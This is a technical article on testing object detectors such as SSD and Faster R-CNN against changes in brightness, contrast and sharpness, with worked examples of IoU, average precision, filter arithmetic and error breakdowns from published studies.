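# Brightness, Contrast and Sharpness Changes as Robustness Tests for Object Detectors

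## Object detectors, their errors, and three kinds of image change

An object detector is a program that finds and labels objects in an image. Given a photograph of a street, it produces a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use detectors to locate other road users, so it matters whether a detector still works at dusk, in glare, or when the lens has drifted out of focus. One easy way to test this is to take photographs whose contents are already known, reduce their brightness, contrast or sharpness by a measured amount, and run the detector again.

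Changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness are photometric, meaning that they alter pixel values but leave every object in its place. Brightness is the overall level of the pixel values, contrast is their spread around the mean, and sharpness is the strength of fine detail and edges.

### How SSD and Faster R-CNN find objects

Both detectors are convolutional neural networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights across the image and computes how well the patch at each position matches the weights. These values form a feature map, a grid of numbers usually coarser than the image. Later layers repeat the operation on the feature maps from earlier layers.

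*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) described a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. The detector starts from a fixed set of rectangles, called default boxes, that tile the image in several sizes and shapes. These boxes belong to six feature maps of decreasing resolution. The finer maps are used to detect small objects and the coarser maps large ones. For each default box, the network computes a score for each class and four offsets that shift and stretch the box towards the object. The version for images of 300 by 300 pixels scores 8,732 boxes, nearly all of them on background. SSD discards scores below 0.01 and then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the highest-scoring box where several boxes of the same class overlap heavily.

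Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. The first stage is a small region proposal network on top of the last shared feature map. At each position, this network uses nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, or roughly 20,000 anchors for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. For each anchor, it predicts corrected coordinates and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains an object of any class. After removing duplicates, the detector passes the best-ranked proposals, up to 300 in the main experiments, to the second stage, which classifies each region and adjusts its box again.

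An object can therefore drop out of Faster R-CNN before it reaches the classifier. Ren and colleagues tested how much the ranking matters by replacing top-ranked proposals with randomly chosen ones. With the 100 top-ranked proposals, a test version of the detector scored 55.1% mAP (a measure of mean accuracy, explained below), compared with 44.6% for 100 random proposals. With 1,000 proposals, the ranking made almost no difference. If darkening an image lowers a pedestrian's objectness score far enough, the pedestrian drops off a short list of proposals, and even a good second-stage classifier cannot detect it.

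SSD was attractive when it came out because it was fast. Liu and colleagues reported 59 images a second, against 7 for Faster R-CNN, at similar accuracy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of everyday photographs with 20 classes. SSD did much worse on small objects than on large ones, and the small objects in a street scene are often the distant ones. Faster R-CNN is now old, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists autonomous driving among the detector's applications.

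Liu and colleagues trained SSD on randomly cropped images with some photometric distortion, whereas the Faster R-CNN they compared it with was trained only on the original images and their mirror images. If SSD loses less accuracy than Faster R-CNN when images are darkened, this may be mostly due to the difference in training rather than the architecture.

### Counting the errors

To score a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with the ground truth, the boxes and classes that human annotators assigned. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If a car's true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the detected box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels, the combined area is 12,000 pixels, and the IoU is 0.67.

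Whether that counts as finding the car depends on the benchmark. PASCAL VOC requires an IoU of 0.5, so the detection passes. KITTI, a set of street images recorded from a car driving around Karlsruhe, requires 0.7 for cars (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020, *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*), so the detection fails. This failure produces two errors, a false positive because the box matches no real object and a false negative because the car has no matching box.

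A box with the wrong class also counts as two errors, since a cyclist labelled "pedestrian" is a false positive for pedestrians and a false negative for cyclists. Liu and colleagues sorted SSD's false positives into poor localisation, confusion with a similar class, confusion with some other class, and confusion with background. SSD placed its boxes more accurately than R-CNN, an ancestor of Faster R-CNN, but confused similar classes more often, especially animals. For a vehicle, missing a van is much more serious than labelling it a car, because the vehicle can still brake for a mislabelled obstacle detected in roughly the right place.

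Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which a detection is discarded. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off across thresholds for one class. Suppose a set of images contains four cars and the detector returns four boxes, which the evaluator checks in order from highest score to lowest.

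| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

KITTI uses 40 evenly spaced recall levels and assigns each the best precision that the detector achieves at that recall or higher. The 20 levels up to 0.50 get 1.00, the next 10 get 0.75, and the last 10 get 0 because the detector never finds the fourth car. The AP is their mean, (20 + 7.5)/40, or about 0.69. Averaging AP over all classes gives the mAP. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU requirements, which can affect the score a good deal. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, one version of SSD scored 41.2% at an IoU of 0.5 and 23.4% at 0.75.

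AP depends only on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Suppose a darker image halves all four confidences in the table, to 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. The order is the same, so AP is still 0.69, but a vehicle that acts only on detections scoring 0.5 or more would go from acting on three cars to acting on none. Evaluators normally keep even very weak detections when they compute AP. Liu and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.01, though they drew only boxes scoring above 0.6 in their example pictures. A test that reports AP alone can therefore miss this kind of failure, but a count of false negatives at a fixed threshold will catch it.

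### How a camera sets the three properties

The same street can produce quite different pixel values, depending on the camera. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, a method for designing a camera together with the detector it feeds, model the value *I* of a pixel as

*I* = *E* · *G* · *φ*

where *φ* is the light reaching the pixel, *E* is the exposure time and *G* is the gain, the factor by which the camera amplifies the sensor's signal. Values above the maximum, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image, become 255.

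Doubling the exposure time *E* brightens the picture as much as doubling the gain *G*, but a longer exposure blurs anything that moves, while a higher gain amplifies the noise, the random variation between pixels. In the noise model that Yan and colleagues use, doubling the gain doubles both the signal and the noise, whereas doubling the exposure time doubles the signal but increases the noise from the light itself by a factor of only about 1.4. On a dark road, a camera's image will therefore be either blurry or noisy, depending on how the automatic exposure program sets *E* and *G* for each frame.

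The sensor's raw readings then go through the camera's image signal processor (ISP), which turns them into a finished image. *FreqAdapt* (2026) gives the usual order of its steps. The first is demosaicing. Each sensor pixel records only red, green or blue, so the ISP estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels. White balance and colour conversion follow. Tone mapping then compresses the scene's wide range of light into the narrow range of a display, which largely determines the image's contrast. Finally, sharpening boosts fine detail to compensate for the softness caused by the lens and demosaicing.

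Manufacturers tune these steps to their own preferences. According to *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), two camera makers can buy the same ISP hardware and still produce pictures that look different. So moving a detector from one camera model to another may change the brightness, contrast and sharpness of its input images, even when nothing is broken and the weather is the same.

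### The three changes as arithmetic

Test engineers imitate these effects on finished images with one line of arithmetic per pixel. The usual formulas go back to Haeberli and Voorhies, in *Image Processing By Interpolation and Extrapolation*, who noticed that a single recipe covers all three properties: blend the image with a degraded version of itself. A blending factor between 0 and 1 moves the image towards the degraded version, and a factor above 1 pushes it away. Pillow's *Source code for PIL.ImageEnhance*, from a widely used Python imaging library, follows the recipe and cites their article. For brightness the degraded version is a black image, for contrast a uniform grey at the image's mean, and for sharpness a smoothed copy. With *x* for the old pixel value and *x′* for the new one, this gives:

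- brightness: *x′* = *ax*, or in other tools *x′* = *x* + *b*
- contrast: *x′* = *m* + *k*(*x* − *m*), where *m* is the mean of the image
- sharpness: *x′* = *s* + *f*(*x* − *s*), where *s* is the pixel's value in the smoothed copy

The results of each formula are then clipped, so values below 0 become 0 and values above 255 become 255. Setting *a*, *k* or *f* to 1, or *b* to 0, returns the clean image.

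A row of four pixels with values 60, 60, 120 and 120 is enough to show what the formulas do. The row has a mean of 90 and a step of 60 in the middle, which forms an edge like the side of a dark car against a lighter road.

| Change | Pixel row | Step at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 60, 120, 120 | 60 |
| Add 40 | 100, 100, 160, 160 | 60 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 90, 90, 180, 180 | 90 |
| Contrast 0.5 | 75, 75, 105, 105 | 30 |
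| Sharpness 2 | 60, 40, 140, 120 | 100 |
| Sharpness 0 | 60, 80, 100, 120 | 20 |
| Multiply by 4.5 | 255, 255, 255, 255 | 0 |

For the sharpness rows, each smoothed value is the mean of a pixel and its two neighbours. For the second pixel this is (60 + 60 + 120)/3 = 80, and with *f* = 2 the new value is 80 + 2 × (60 − 80) = 40. The third pixel has a smoothed value of 100 and ends at 140. The two outer pixels keep their values, assuming the row continues unchanged on either side. The pixel on the dark side of the edge is now darker than any in the original row, and the pixel on the light side is lighter than any. This is the overshoot that an ISP's sharpening step should avoid. A different smoothing filter would give different numbers but the same pattern.

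Adding and multiplying are both called "brightness" changes, but only multiplying changes the edge. Multiplying by 1.5 has the same effect as setting the contrast to 1.5 and then adding 45, so a brightness test in Pillow is partly a contrast test. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), whose program *DeepTest* checks neural networks that steer cars, added 10 to 100 to every pixel for brightness and multiplied every pixel by 1.2 to 3.0 for contrast. In Pillow, that multiplication is the brightness adjustment. Two studies can therefore report opposite findings about "brightness" without contradicting each other, and readers need the formulas to tell whether the findings conflict.

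In the last row of the table, multiplying by 4.5 takes 60 to 270 and 120 to 540. Clipping sets both to 255, which erases the edge, and no later step can recover it. Without clipping, the brightness and contrast changes lose little information beyond rounding error.

None of this arithmetic exactly reproduces what a camera does. Raw readings are proportional to light, as *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) explains, so a change of exposure multiplies them. In *AdaptiveISP* (2024), an image processor tuned for object detection, the multiplier is 2 to the power *p*, with *p* between −3.5 and 3.5, or from about 1/11 to 11. In a finished image, pixel values are no longer proportional to light because of tone mapping. Haeberli and Voorhies warned that blending should be done on linear values for this reason, but Pillow applies the formulas to whatever values the image contains.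 Editing also does not add the noise or motion blur that a real change of gain or exposure time would cause, so in that respect an artificially darkened daytime photograph is easier for a detector than a photograph taken at night.

### Sweeps

A sweep applies one change at a series of strengths to the same images and records the detector's errors at each. Ceccarelli and Secci, for example, ran six detectors on KITTI images at ten settings of Pillow's brightness factor: 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5, 10 and 15. The resulting curve for each detector shows where errors begin and how fast they grow. Public benchmarks similarly use numbered severity levels, usually 1 to 5.

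The spacing of the steps affects what a sweep can reveal. At a factor of 4.5, every pixel value above 56 turns white, so at half of those ten settings little detail survives outside the darkest regions. Only two settings darken the image without turning it completely black. A sweep spaced like this can show that extreme overexposure ruins detection, but it reveals little about the difference between noon and late afternoon. An average over all ten settings would mostly reflect the overexposed half.

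Sweeps need no new annotation because the original labels still apply. A car in a darkened photograph occupies the same pixels as before, so its bounding box is still correct. Tian and colleagues used the same idea to test steering networks. The right steering angle for a stretch of road should hardly change with the light, so a large change in the network's output points to an error. They call such a rule a metamorphic relation, which states how two outputs should relate when nobody can specify the correct output directly. The approach works less well for geometric changes, because the right steering angle is no longer obvious after the image is rotated by 30 degrees. Photometric changes can also make the labels misleading. At a brightness factor of 0, the image is black but the car is still labelled, so failing to detect it shouldn't count as an error.

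A sweep also differs from an adversarial attack, in which an attacker uses the model's responses to search for the most damaging pixel changes, which are often too small for a person to notice. In a sweep, the tester fixes the formula and the strengths beforehand and gives every detector the same images. A successful attack shows that a harmful input exists, which matters if somebody might want to construct one, but it doesn't show how often passing clouds or a badly adjusted camera would cause the same mistake. A sweep comes closer to estimating that frequency, provided its settings resemble what cameras on the road produce. Doing well in a sweep is not evidence that a detector can resist attacks, because varying a single brightness factor produces only a tiny fraction of the images an attacker could try.

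## How a change in pixel values becomes a detection error

A convolutional detector computes boxes from pixels in a series of arithmetic steps. Its weights are fixed after training, so a change in brightness or contrast can be traced through each step until the detector misses an object. The effect on a single filter's output can be calculated exactly. Experiments are needed to measure how much each step matters in a whole detector, which has millions of weights, and they have only partly answered this.

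### From pixels to filter responses

The detector first normalises the input by subtracting a constant from each colour channel, usually the channel's average over a large set of training photographs. Many versions then divide by a second constant. Neither constant depends on the image, so a photograph at half brightness is still dark when it enters the network. If the detector instead subtracted each image's own mean and divided by its own standard deviation, a uniform change of brightness or contrast would cancel out, apart from clipping and rounding, but a local change such as a shadow across half the road would not.

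Next comes convolution. A filter multiplies the values in a small patch by its weights and adds up the products. Take a filter with the weights −1 and 1, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. On a row of pixels with values 60, 60, 120 and 120, its response is 60 at the edge and 0 elsewhere. Adding 40 to every pixel leaves the response at 160 − 100 = 60. The same is true of any filter whose weights sum to zero, because adding *b* to every pixel changes the response by

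*b* · (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*) = *b* · 0 = 0

Lowering the contrast to a factor *k* pulls every pixel towards the image's mean. The mean cancels out of the response, as an added constant does, but the differences between pixels are multiplied by *k*, and so is the response. At half contrast, the edge gives a response of 30 instead of 60.

Added brightness changes the filter's response only when pixels clip at 255. Adding 160 turns the row into 220, 220, 255 and 255, and the response falls from 60 to 35. Adding 195 or more makes the whole row white and reduces the response to 0. If detectors relied mainly on such filters, errors should increase little at first and then steeply as more brightness is added.

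However, training does not force a filter's weights to sum to zero. A filter that responds to dark surfaces, or to a particular shade of blue, needs weights with a nonzero sum. If they sum to 0.5, adding 40 to every pixel raises the response by 20 everywhere.

### Biases, ReLU and batch normalisation

After the convolution, the layer adds a learned constant called a bias, then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0. For example, if a balanced filter gives a response of 3 at the outline of a car and its bias is −1, the layer outputs 2.

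| Contrast | Filter response | With bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |

At a contrast of 0.4, the filter's output falls to 10% of its value on the clean image. At 0.3 the output is zero, so this filter passes no trace of the outline to later layers. In general, the output at contrast *k* is max(0, *kr* + *b*), where *r* is the clean response and *b* is the bias. If the bias is negative, the output reaches zero at *k* = −*b*/*r*, which is one third here. Fainter outlines disappear after a smaller loss of contrast. If a pedestrian in a dark coat produces a response of only 1.5, the output reaches zero at a contrast of 0.67.

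The biases cause this. In a network of convolutions and ReLUs without biases, multiplying the input by *k* would multiply every output by *k*, and the order of the raw scores would stay the same. With biases, some features vanish while others survive, so the pattern of features changes as well as its strength. The original SSD and Faster R-CNN were both built on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, and the arithmetic for one filter is not enough to predict whether the losses build up or partly offset each other across those layers.

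The same threshold can also create false positives. A response of 0.9 with a bias of −1 gives no output on the clean image. Sharpening with a factor of 2 increases the difference in pixel values across the example edge from 60 to 100, which would raise that response to 1.5 and the output to 0.5. A reflection or poster that was too faint to produce an output may then contribute to a false detection.

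Many later detectors add batch normalisation between the convolution and the ReLU. It computes

*y* = *γ*(*r* − *μ*)/*σ* + *β*

where *γ* and *β* are learned constants. During training, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's responses over the current batch of images. Afterwards the layer normally uses stored averages from training, so it becomes one more fixed scale and offset. With *μ* = 1, *σ* = 1, *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0, it gives exactly the outputs in the table. If the layer recomputed its statistics on images at a contrast of 0.3, both *μ* and *σ* would shrink to 0.3, and the output would be (0.9 − 0.3)/0.3 = 2, the same as on the clean image. It is conjecture how much of a real detector's loss comes from the stored statistics. They cannot explain failures of the original SSD and Faster R-CNN, because VGG-16 has no batch normalisation.

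SSD has one step that adjusts to each image. On the finest of its six feature maps, it rescales the list of feature values at every position to a common length, initially 20. Values of 6 and 8, for example, have a length of 10, so the step doubles them to 12 and 16. If low contrast halves them to 3 and 4, the result is still 12 and 16. This could protect the small objects that SSD finds on that map. But if the weaker value has already dropped to 0, the result is 0 and 20, a different pattern. Any benefit in poor light is a guess, because Liu and colleagues added the step to deal with values on this map having a different scale from those on the other maps.

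### From features to boxes

The last layers compute a raw score for every class at each box, with background as one of the classes. The softmax function converts these scores into confidences that add up to 1. With only two classes, car and background, the confidence for "car" is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the car's raw score minus the background's. The confidence is 0.88 when *d* is 2, 0.62 when *d* is 0.5, and 0.38 when *d* is −0.5. If the confidence threshold is 0.5, a gradual loss of contrast can cause a sudden miss, because the detector stops reporting the car once *d* reaches zero.

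When an object's features fade, the prediction for its box probably shifts towards "background" rather than towards another class. SSD's training uses up to three background boxes for every box that matches an object. *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015), which describes the second stage that Faster R-CNN later adopted, uses the same ratio. Training with this ratio may teach a network to classify boxes with weak evidence as background, though this too is an inference from the training method.

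Finally, non-maximum suppression removes duplicates by keeping the most confident of several overlapping boxes, so a small shift in confidence can change which box is kept. Suppose two overlapping boxes cover one car. Box A has an IoU of 0.8 with the car and a confidence of 0.70, while box B has an IoU of 0.45 and a confidence of 0.60. The detector keeps A and removes B. If darkening the image lowers A's confidence to 0.52 and B's to 0.55, the detector keeps B and removes A. Both boxes still pass a confidence threshold of 0.5, but B fails an IoU requirement of 0.5, so the evaluator counts B as a false positive and the car as a false negative.

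### Blur and small objects

Loss of sharpness should hurt detection of small objects most. If smoothing replaces each pixel with the average of the 11 pixels centered on it in its row, a stripe 3 pixels wide and 60 levels brighter than its surroundings keeps a contrast of only about 16 (60 × 3/11). A stripe 30 pixels wide keeps the full 60 in its middle, and only its edges soften. An object ten times farther away is a tenth as wide in the image, so the two stripes could be the same pedestrian's leg at two distances.

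Small objects also produce fewer features, so losing some of them matters more. In Faster R-CNN, neighbouring positions on the last shared feature map lie 16 pixels apart, as Ren and colleagues report, so a pedestrian 20 pixels tall covers little more than one position. Liu and colleagues suggest that small objects may leave no information in SSD's top layers.

In *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors*, Borji (2020) tested this prediction on COCO's 5,000 validation images. He applied a Gaussian blur, a weighted average over 11 × 11 pixels, and ran four trained detectors. RetinaNet, which scores a dense grid of anchors, and FCOS, which works without anchors, are both one-stage detectors. COCO defines small objects as those covering less than 32 × 32 pixels and large objects as those covering more than 96 × 96. The scores are AP averaged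 over several IoU requirements.

| Detector | Small, clean | Small, blurred | Large, clean | Large, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.5 | 3.8 | 46.6 | 31.5 |
| SSD512 | 11.8 | 2.0 | 44.7 | 30.9 |
| RetinaNet | 23.5 | 5.1 | 52.6 | 39.0 |
| FCOS | 26.5 | 5.3 | 54.5 | 37.4 |

All four detectors kept about a fifth of their AP on small objects and at least two thirds on large ones, which is good evidence for the prediction. In absolute terms, however, SSD512, the version of SSD for images of 512 by 512 pixels, lost less on small objects (9.8 points) than on large ones (13.8 points), because its AP on small objects was low to begin with.

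Lost detail in the object itself may not explain the result, because blur also degrades the object's surroundings. When Borji placed single objects on a white background, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 21.5 to 7.5 on small objects but rose slightly on large ones, so the detector evidently relies on the surroundings to detect small objects. Blurring only the objects in one set of images and only the backgrounds in another could separate the two causes.

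Brightness and contrast changes alter the pixels of large and small objects alike, so the stripe argument does not apply to them. Detection accuracy may still fall more for small objects because fewer features support each detection. Borji's experiment did not include brightness or contrast changes.

### Objects that never reach the classifier

Faster R-CNN cannot detect a pedestrian if no region proposal covers them. SSD instead scores default boxes without a proposal step, and these boxes are the same in a clean image and a darkened one. A photometric change can therefore make SSD miss an object only by altering its scores or its box corrections.

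Faster R-CNN's first stage selects proposals by rank, so poor light does not necessarily make it lose objects there. If darkening lowered every objectness score in the same proportion, the same 300 proposals would go forward. A pedestrian is lost at this stage only if other regions push them out of the top 300, as might happen to someone standing in shade while the rest of the street is in sunlight. The final confidence threshold is absolute, so a uniform fall in scores can still cause missed detections at that point.

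Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, measured how often each step fails. For every missed object, they checked in turn whether any proposal had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object, whether the correction had moved the box away, whether the classifier had given the right class a score of at least 0.3, and whether duplicate removal had discarded a correct detection. They compared Faster R-CNN with RetinaNet on COCO and on ExDark, a collection of 7,363 photographs taken in low light. The table gives the percentage of missed objects due to each cause.

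| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proposal or anchor on the object | 20.0 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Box correction moved off the object | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Object classified as background | 58.2 | 77.9 | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| Object classified as another class | 12.2 | 9.5 | 23.0 | 20.4 |
| Correct detection removed as a duplicate | 7.1 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 12.7 |

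Faster R-CNN's proposal stage loses roughly 6% of all objects in COCO, but the detector missed fewer objects overall than RetinaNet, 28.8% against 32.7%. The proposal stage filters out much of the background, which leaves the classifier fewer chances to mistake an object for background. In both detectors, the most common failure by far was a well-placed box that the classifier labelled as background, which fits the expectation that classifiers tend to predict background when the evidence for an object is weak.

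The proposal stage accounted for a smaller share of the misses on ExDark's low-light photographs than on COCO, which is weak evidence against the idea that darkness severely impairs that stage. The evidence is weak because ExDark shows different scenes, has only 12 classes, and consists of photographs that people chose to put on the internet. A proper test would darken the same images in steps and count proposal failures at each step. Miller and colleagues did not do this. They also did not test SSD, whose 8,732 default boxes are far sparser than the 163,206 anchors RetinaNet uses on an image of 640 by 480 pixels.

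The mix of causes behind missed detections differs from one camera to another. On 5,384 images from robots exploring underground, background confusion accounted for 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. To find out why a vehicle's detector fails at dusk, an engineer would have to repeat the analysis on images from that vehicle.

### Training recipes as a rival explanation

SSD and Faster R-CNN differ in design and also in augmentation, the random alteration of training images. To train SSD, Liu and colleagues used either the whole image, a random patch, or a patch with a minimum overlap with the objects, and a patch could be as small as a tenth of the image. They resized the result to the network's input size, mirrored it half the time and applied random photometric distortion. Faster R-CNN kept the simpler method of Fast R-CNN, for which Girshick mirrored images half the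 time and used no other augmentation.

Photometric distortion during training could make a network tolerate poor light by changing its weights. The earlier filter, with a response of 3 and a bias of −1, outputs 0 at a contrast of 0.3. If training includes low-contrast images, the network makes more errors when useful features vanish, and training can reduce those errors by moving the bias to, say, −0.5. The filter then outputs 0.4 at the same contrast. Faster R-CNN's original recipe pushes the weights in this direction much less, because its only variation in contrast comes from the photographs themselves.

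The training recipes could therefore explain a difference between the two detectors as well as the architectures could, and published results do not measure how large the training effect is. When Liu and colleagues turned off all of SSD's extra augmentation at once, its mAP on clean PASCAL VOC images fell from 74.3% to 65.5%, but this drop does not isolate the effect of the photometric changes. They expected Faster R-CNN to gain less from their augmentation because its second stage already tolerates shifts in an object's position, but that argument applies to cropping, not brightness.

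Even a comparison under blur has this problem. In Borji's test, SSD512 kept 52% of its overall AP and Faster R-CNN kept 47%. SSD's training recipe doesn't deliberately blur images, but it enlarges small patches to the full input size, which softens them, so SSD may have learned to handle some softness. Image size could also explain the difference. SSD300, the version of SSD for small inputs, shrinks a street image from 1,200 pixels wide to 300, which discards much of the fine detail that a mild blur would remove. For Faster R-CNN, Ren and colleagues resize images so that the shorter side is 600 pixels, which preserves more detail that blur can then remove.

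A fair test would train both detectors with both recipes, using the same images and the same underlying network, and then run the same sweep on all four resulting models. A difference between detectors trained with the same recipe would be evidence about architecture. Comparing two downloaded detectors is still useful to someone choosing between them, since each comes with its training as well as its architecture.

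### Splitting a fall in AP

If a sweep shows AP falling from 60 to 40, the detector may be missing objects, reporting things that are not there, confusing classes or placing boxes badly. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) is a toolbox that sorts errors into six types, using only the detector's output and the ground truth. It measures how much each type lowers AP by correcting all errors of that type and recording how much AP rises.

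| Error | Definition | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Change the class |
| Poor box | Right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Move the box onto the object |
| Both | Wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Delete the detection |
| Duplicate | Correct, but a higher-scoring box already matched the object | Delete the detection |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Delete the detection |
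| Missed object | No detection, not even one with a wrong class or a poor box | Remove the object from the count |

Bolya and colleagues correct each error type starting from the original output. Some other tools correct one type after another and keep the earlier corrections, which inflates the measured effect of whichever type comes last. In the earlier example of four cars, the detections in descending order of confidence are correct, correct, false and correct, and one car goes undetected. Averaged over every recall value instead of 40 levels, the AP is again 0.69. Deleting the false detection first raises it to 0.75, a gain of 0.06. Removing the missed car from the count first raises AP to 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0.75 = 0.92, and deleting the false detection then adds 0.08, about a third more than when it is deleted first.

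Borji corrected each type of error in turn, ending with misses. His "false alarm" step deletes both background detections and most detections with the wrong class, so it cannot separate the two. His figures for clean images start from an AP averaged over several IoU thresholds, but the corrections assume a threshold of 0.5, which makes false alarms look like the largest problem on clean images. Starting from the AP at 0.5, which is 62.6 for FCOS, allows a like-for-like comparison. The table gives the AP points that each correction adds.

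| | FCOS, clean | FCOS, blurred | Faster R-CNN, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP at an IoU of 0.5 | 62.6 | 33.7 | 29.6 |
| Delete false alarms | +7.0 | +9.4 | +7.6 |
| Correct poor boxes | +11.2 | +13.7 | +10.2 |
| Delete duplicates | +4.6 | +8.5 | +7.8 |
| Add missed objects | +14.6 | +34.7 | +44.8 |

The order exaggerates the misses in every column, but it is the same for clean and blurred images. Blur more than doubled the contribution of misses for FCOS and changed the other errors much less. Borji did not break down SSD's errors under blur.

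Heavy JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, has a similar effect. *Analyzing and Mitigating JPEG Compression Defects in Deep Learning* (2020) used *TIDE* to correct each type of error separately and found that most of the errors compression caused in Faster R-CNN were missed objects. Lower sharpness should therefore also cause mostly misses. For brightness and contrast, this expectation is based on the filter arithmetic, not on a controlled test of this kind.

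Missed objects may be the largest source of error even before the images are changed, especially where objects are small. Bolya and colleagues found that misses were a large problem on Cityscapes, a set of detailed street images. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that they also lowered accuracy more than any other error on clean drone photographs, by 10.2 points of mAP, even after improvements aimed at small objects. A tester should therefore report how much each type of error increases from its level on clean images. This also reduces the influence of faulty labels. Of the 100 most confident background errors that Bolya and colleagues examined in one detector's output on COCO, 50 came from bad annotations, and most of those would be present at every step of a sweep.

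Real darkness can add false alarms as well. *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras* (2018) compared the detector YOLO by day and by night. YOLO missed 20% of vehicles by day and 88% at night. Its false-positive rate for vehicles rose from 1% to 29%, partly because it mistook streetlights for headlights. Darkening a daytime photograph would not reproduce that error, because the streetlights in it are off.

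The type of error does not reveal which part of the detector failed. In Miller and colleagues' analysis of COCO, about 40% of the missed objects had a nearby detection with a poor box, but faulty box correction caused at most 2.5% of the misses. Usually the detector had produced a well-placed box and the classifier had scored it too low, so improving box correction would prevent few of these misses.

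All of these breakdowns inherit AP's blindness to a uniform fall in confidence. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, propose an error measure that applies a confidence threshold first, and they use it on both SSD and Faster R-CNN. With an IoU requirement of 0.5, it is

LRP = (sum of (1 − IoU)/0.5 over correct detections + false positives + false negatives) / (correct detections + false positives + false negatives)

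The error ranges from 0, when detection is perfect, to 1, when no detection is correct. In the four-car example, the lowest confidence was 0.5, so every detection passes a confidence threshold of 0.5. This gives three correct detections, one false positive and one false negative. If each correct box has an IoU of 0.8, the error is (3 × 0.4 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.64. If a darker image halves every confidence, no detection passes the threshold, all four cars are missed, and the error rises to 4/4 = 1.

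Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest error across all thresholds. That works for comparing detectors on clean images, but in a sweep it would hide the failure, because lowering the threshold to 0.25 for the darker image brings the error back to 0.64. A vehicle on the road has no labels for choosing a new threshold when the light changes, so the tester should choose the threshold on clean images and keep it for every step of the sweep.

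## Photographing the same objects at different exposures

Wu and Tsotsos (2017), in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms*, varied the camera's settings instead of changing the brightness of finished photographs. They photographed five objects (a bicycle, a bottle, a chair, a potted plant and a TV monitor) at seven levels of room light, eight exposure times and eight gains. With one photograph per combination, this gives 5 × 7 × 8 × 8 = 2,240 images. The light ranged from 50 to 3,200 lux, roughly from a dim living room to daylight under cloud. The paper lists only six of the seven light levels.

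Wu and Tsotsos ran four detectors, all older than SSD and Faster R-CNN. Deformable part models (DPM) look for an arrangement of parts described by hand-designed histograms of edge directions. The bag-of-words detector counts how often each of 1,000 small patterns occurs in a region. R-CNN runs a convolutional network separately on every proposed region. SPP-net runs the convolutional layers once over the whole image and classifies regions from the shared features, as Faster R-CNN later did. All four detectors had been trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, and they were not retrained on the new photographs.

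### The performance tables

For each detector and light level, a table gives the AP at an IoU of 0.5 for every combination of eight exposure times (rows) and eight gains (columns). The exposure times rise from 0.016 milliseconds (ms) to about 22 ms in steps of 3.1 ms. The gains rise from 0 to 21 decibels (dB) in steps of 3 dB, and every 6 dB doubles the signal. Because brightness depends on exposure time multiplied by gain, several cells correspond to equally bright pictures. For example, an exposure of 12.5 ms without gain gives the same brightness as one of 3.1 ms at 12 dB, which amplifies the signal four times.

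Each detector worked at only some combinations of exposure time and gain. Short exposures with low gain worked in bright light, and long exposures with high gain worked in dim light. DPM worked across the widest range of settings and did much better than the other three detectors in low light. The best combination differed from one detector to another.

The second exposure time in the tables is almost 200 times the first, whereas the other seven span a factor of 7. The decline in a detector's performance from well-exposed to nearly black pictures may therefore occur between the first two rows, where the tables have no data.

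A bigger problem is that each cell is based on five photographs, one per object. In DPM's table for 800 lux, 13 of the 64 cells share the top score of 0.82. This score probably means that DPM found four of the five objects and ranked no false positive above them. PASCAL VOC 2007 computes AP by averaging the precision at 11 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A detector with that result has full precision at nine of the levels, so its AP is 9/11, or 0.82.

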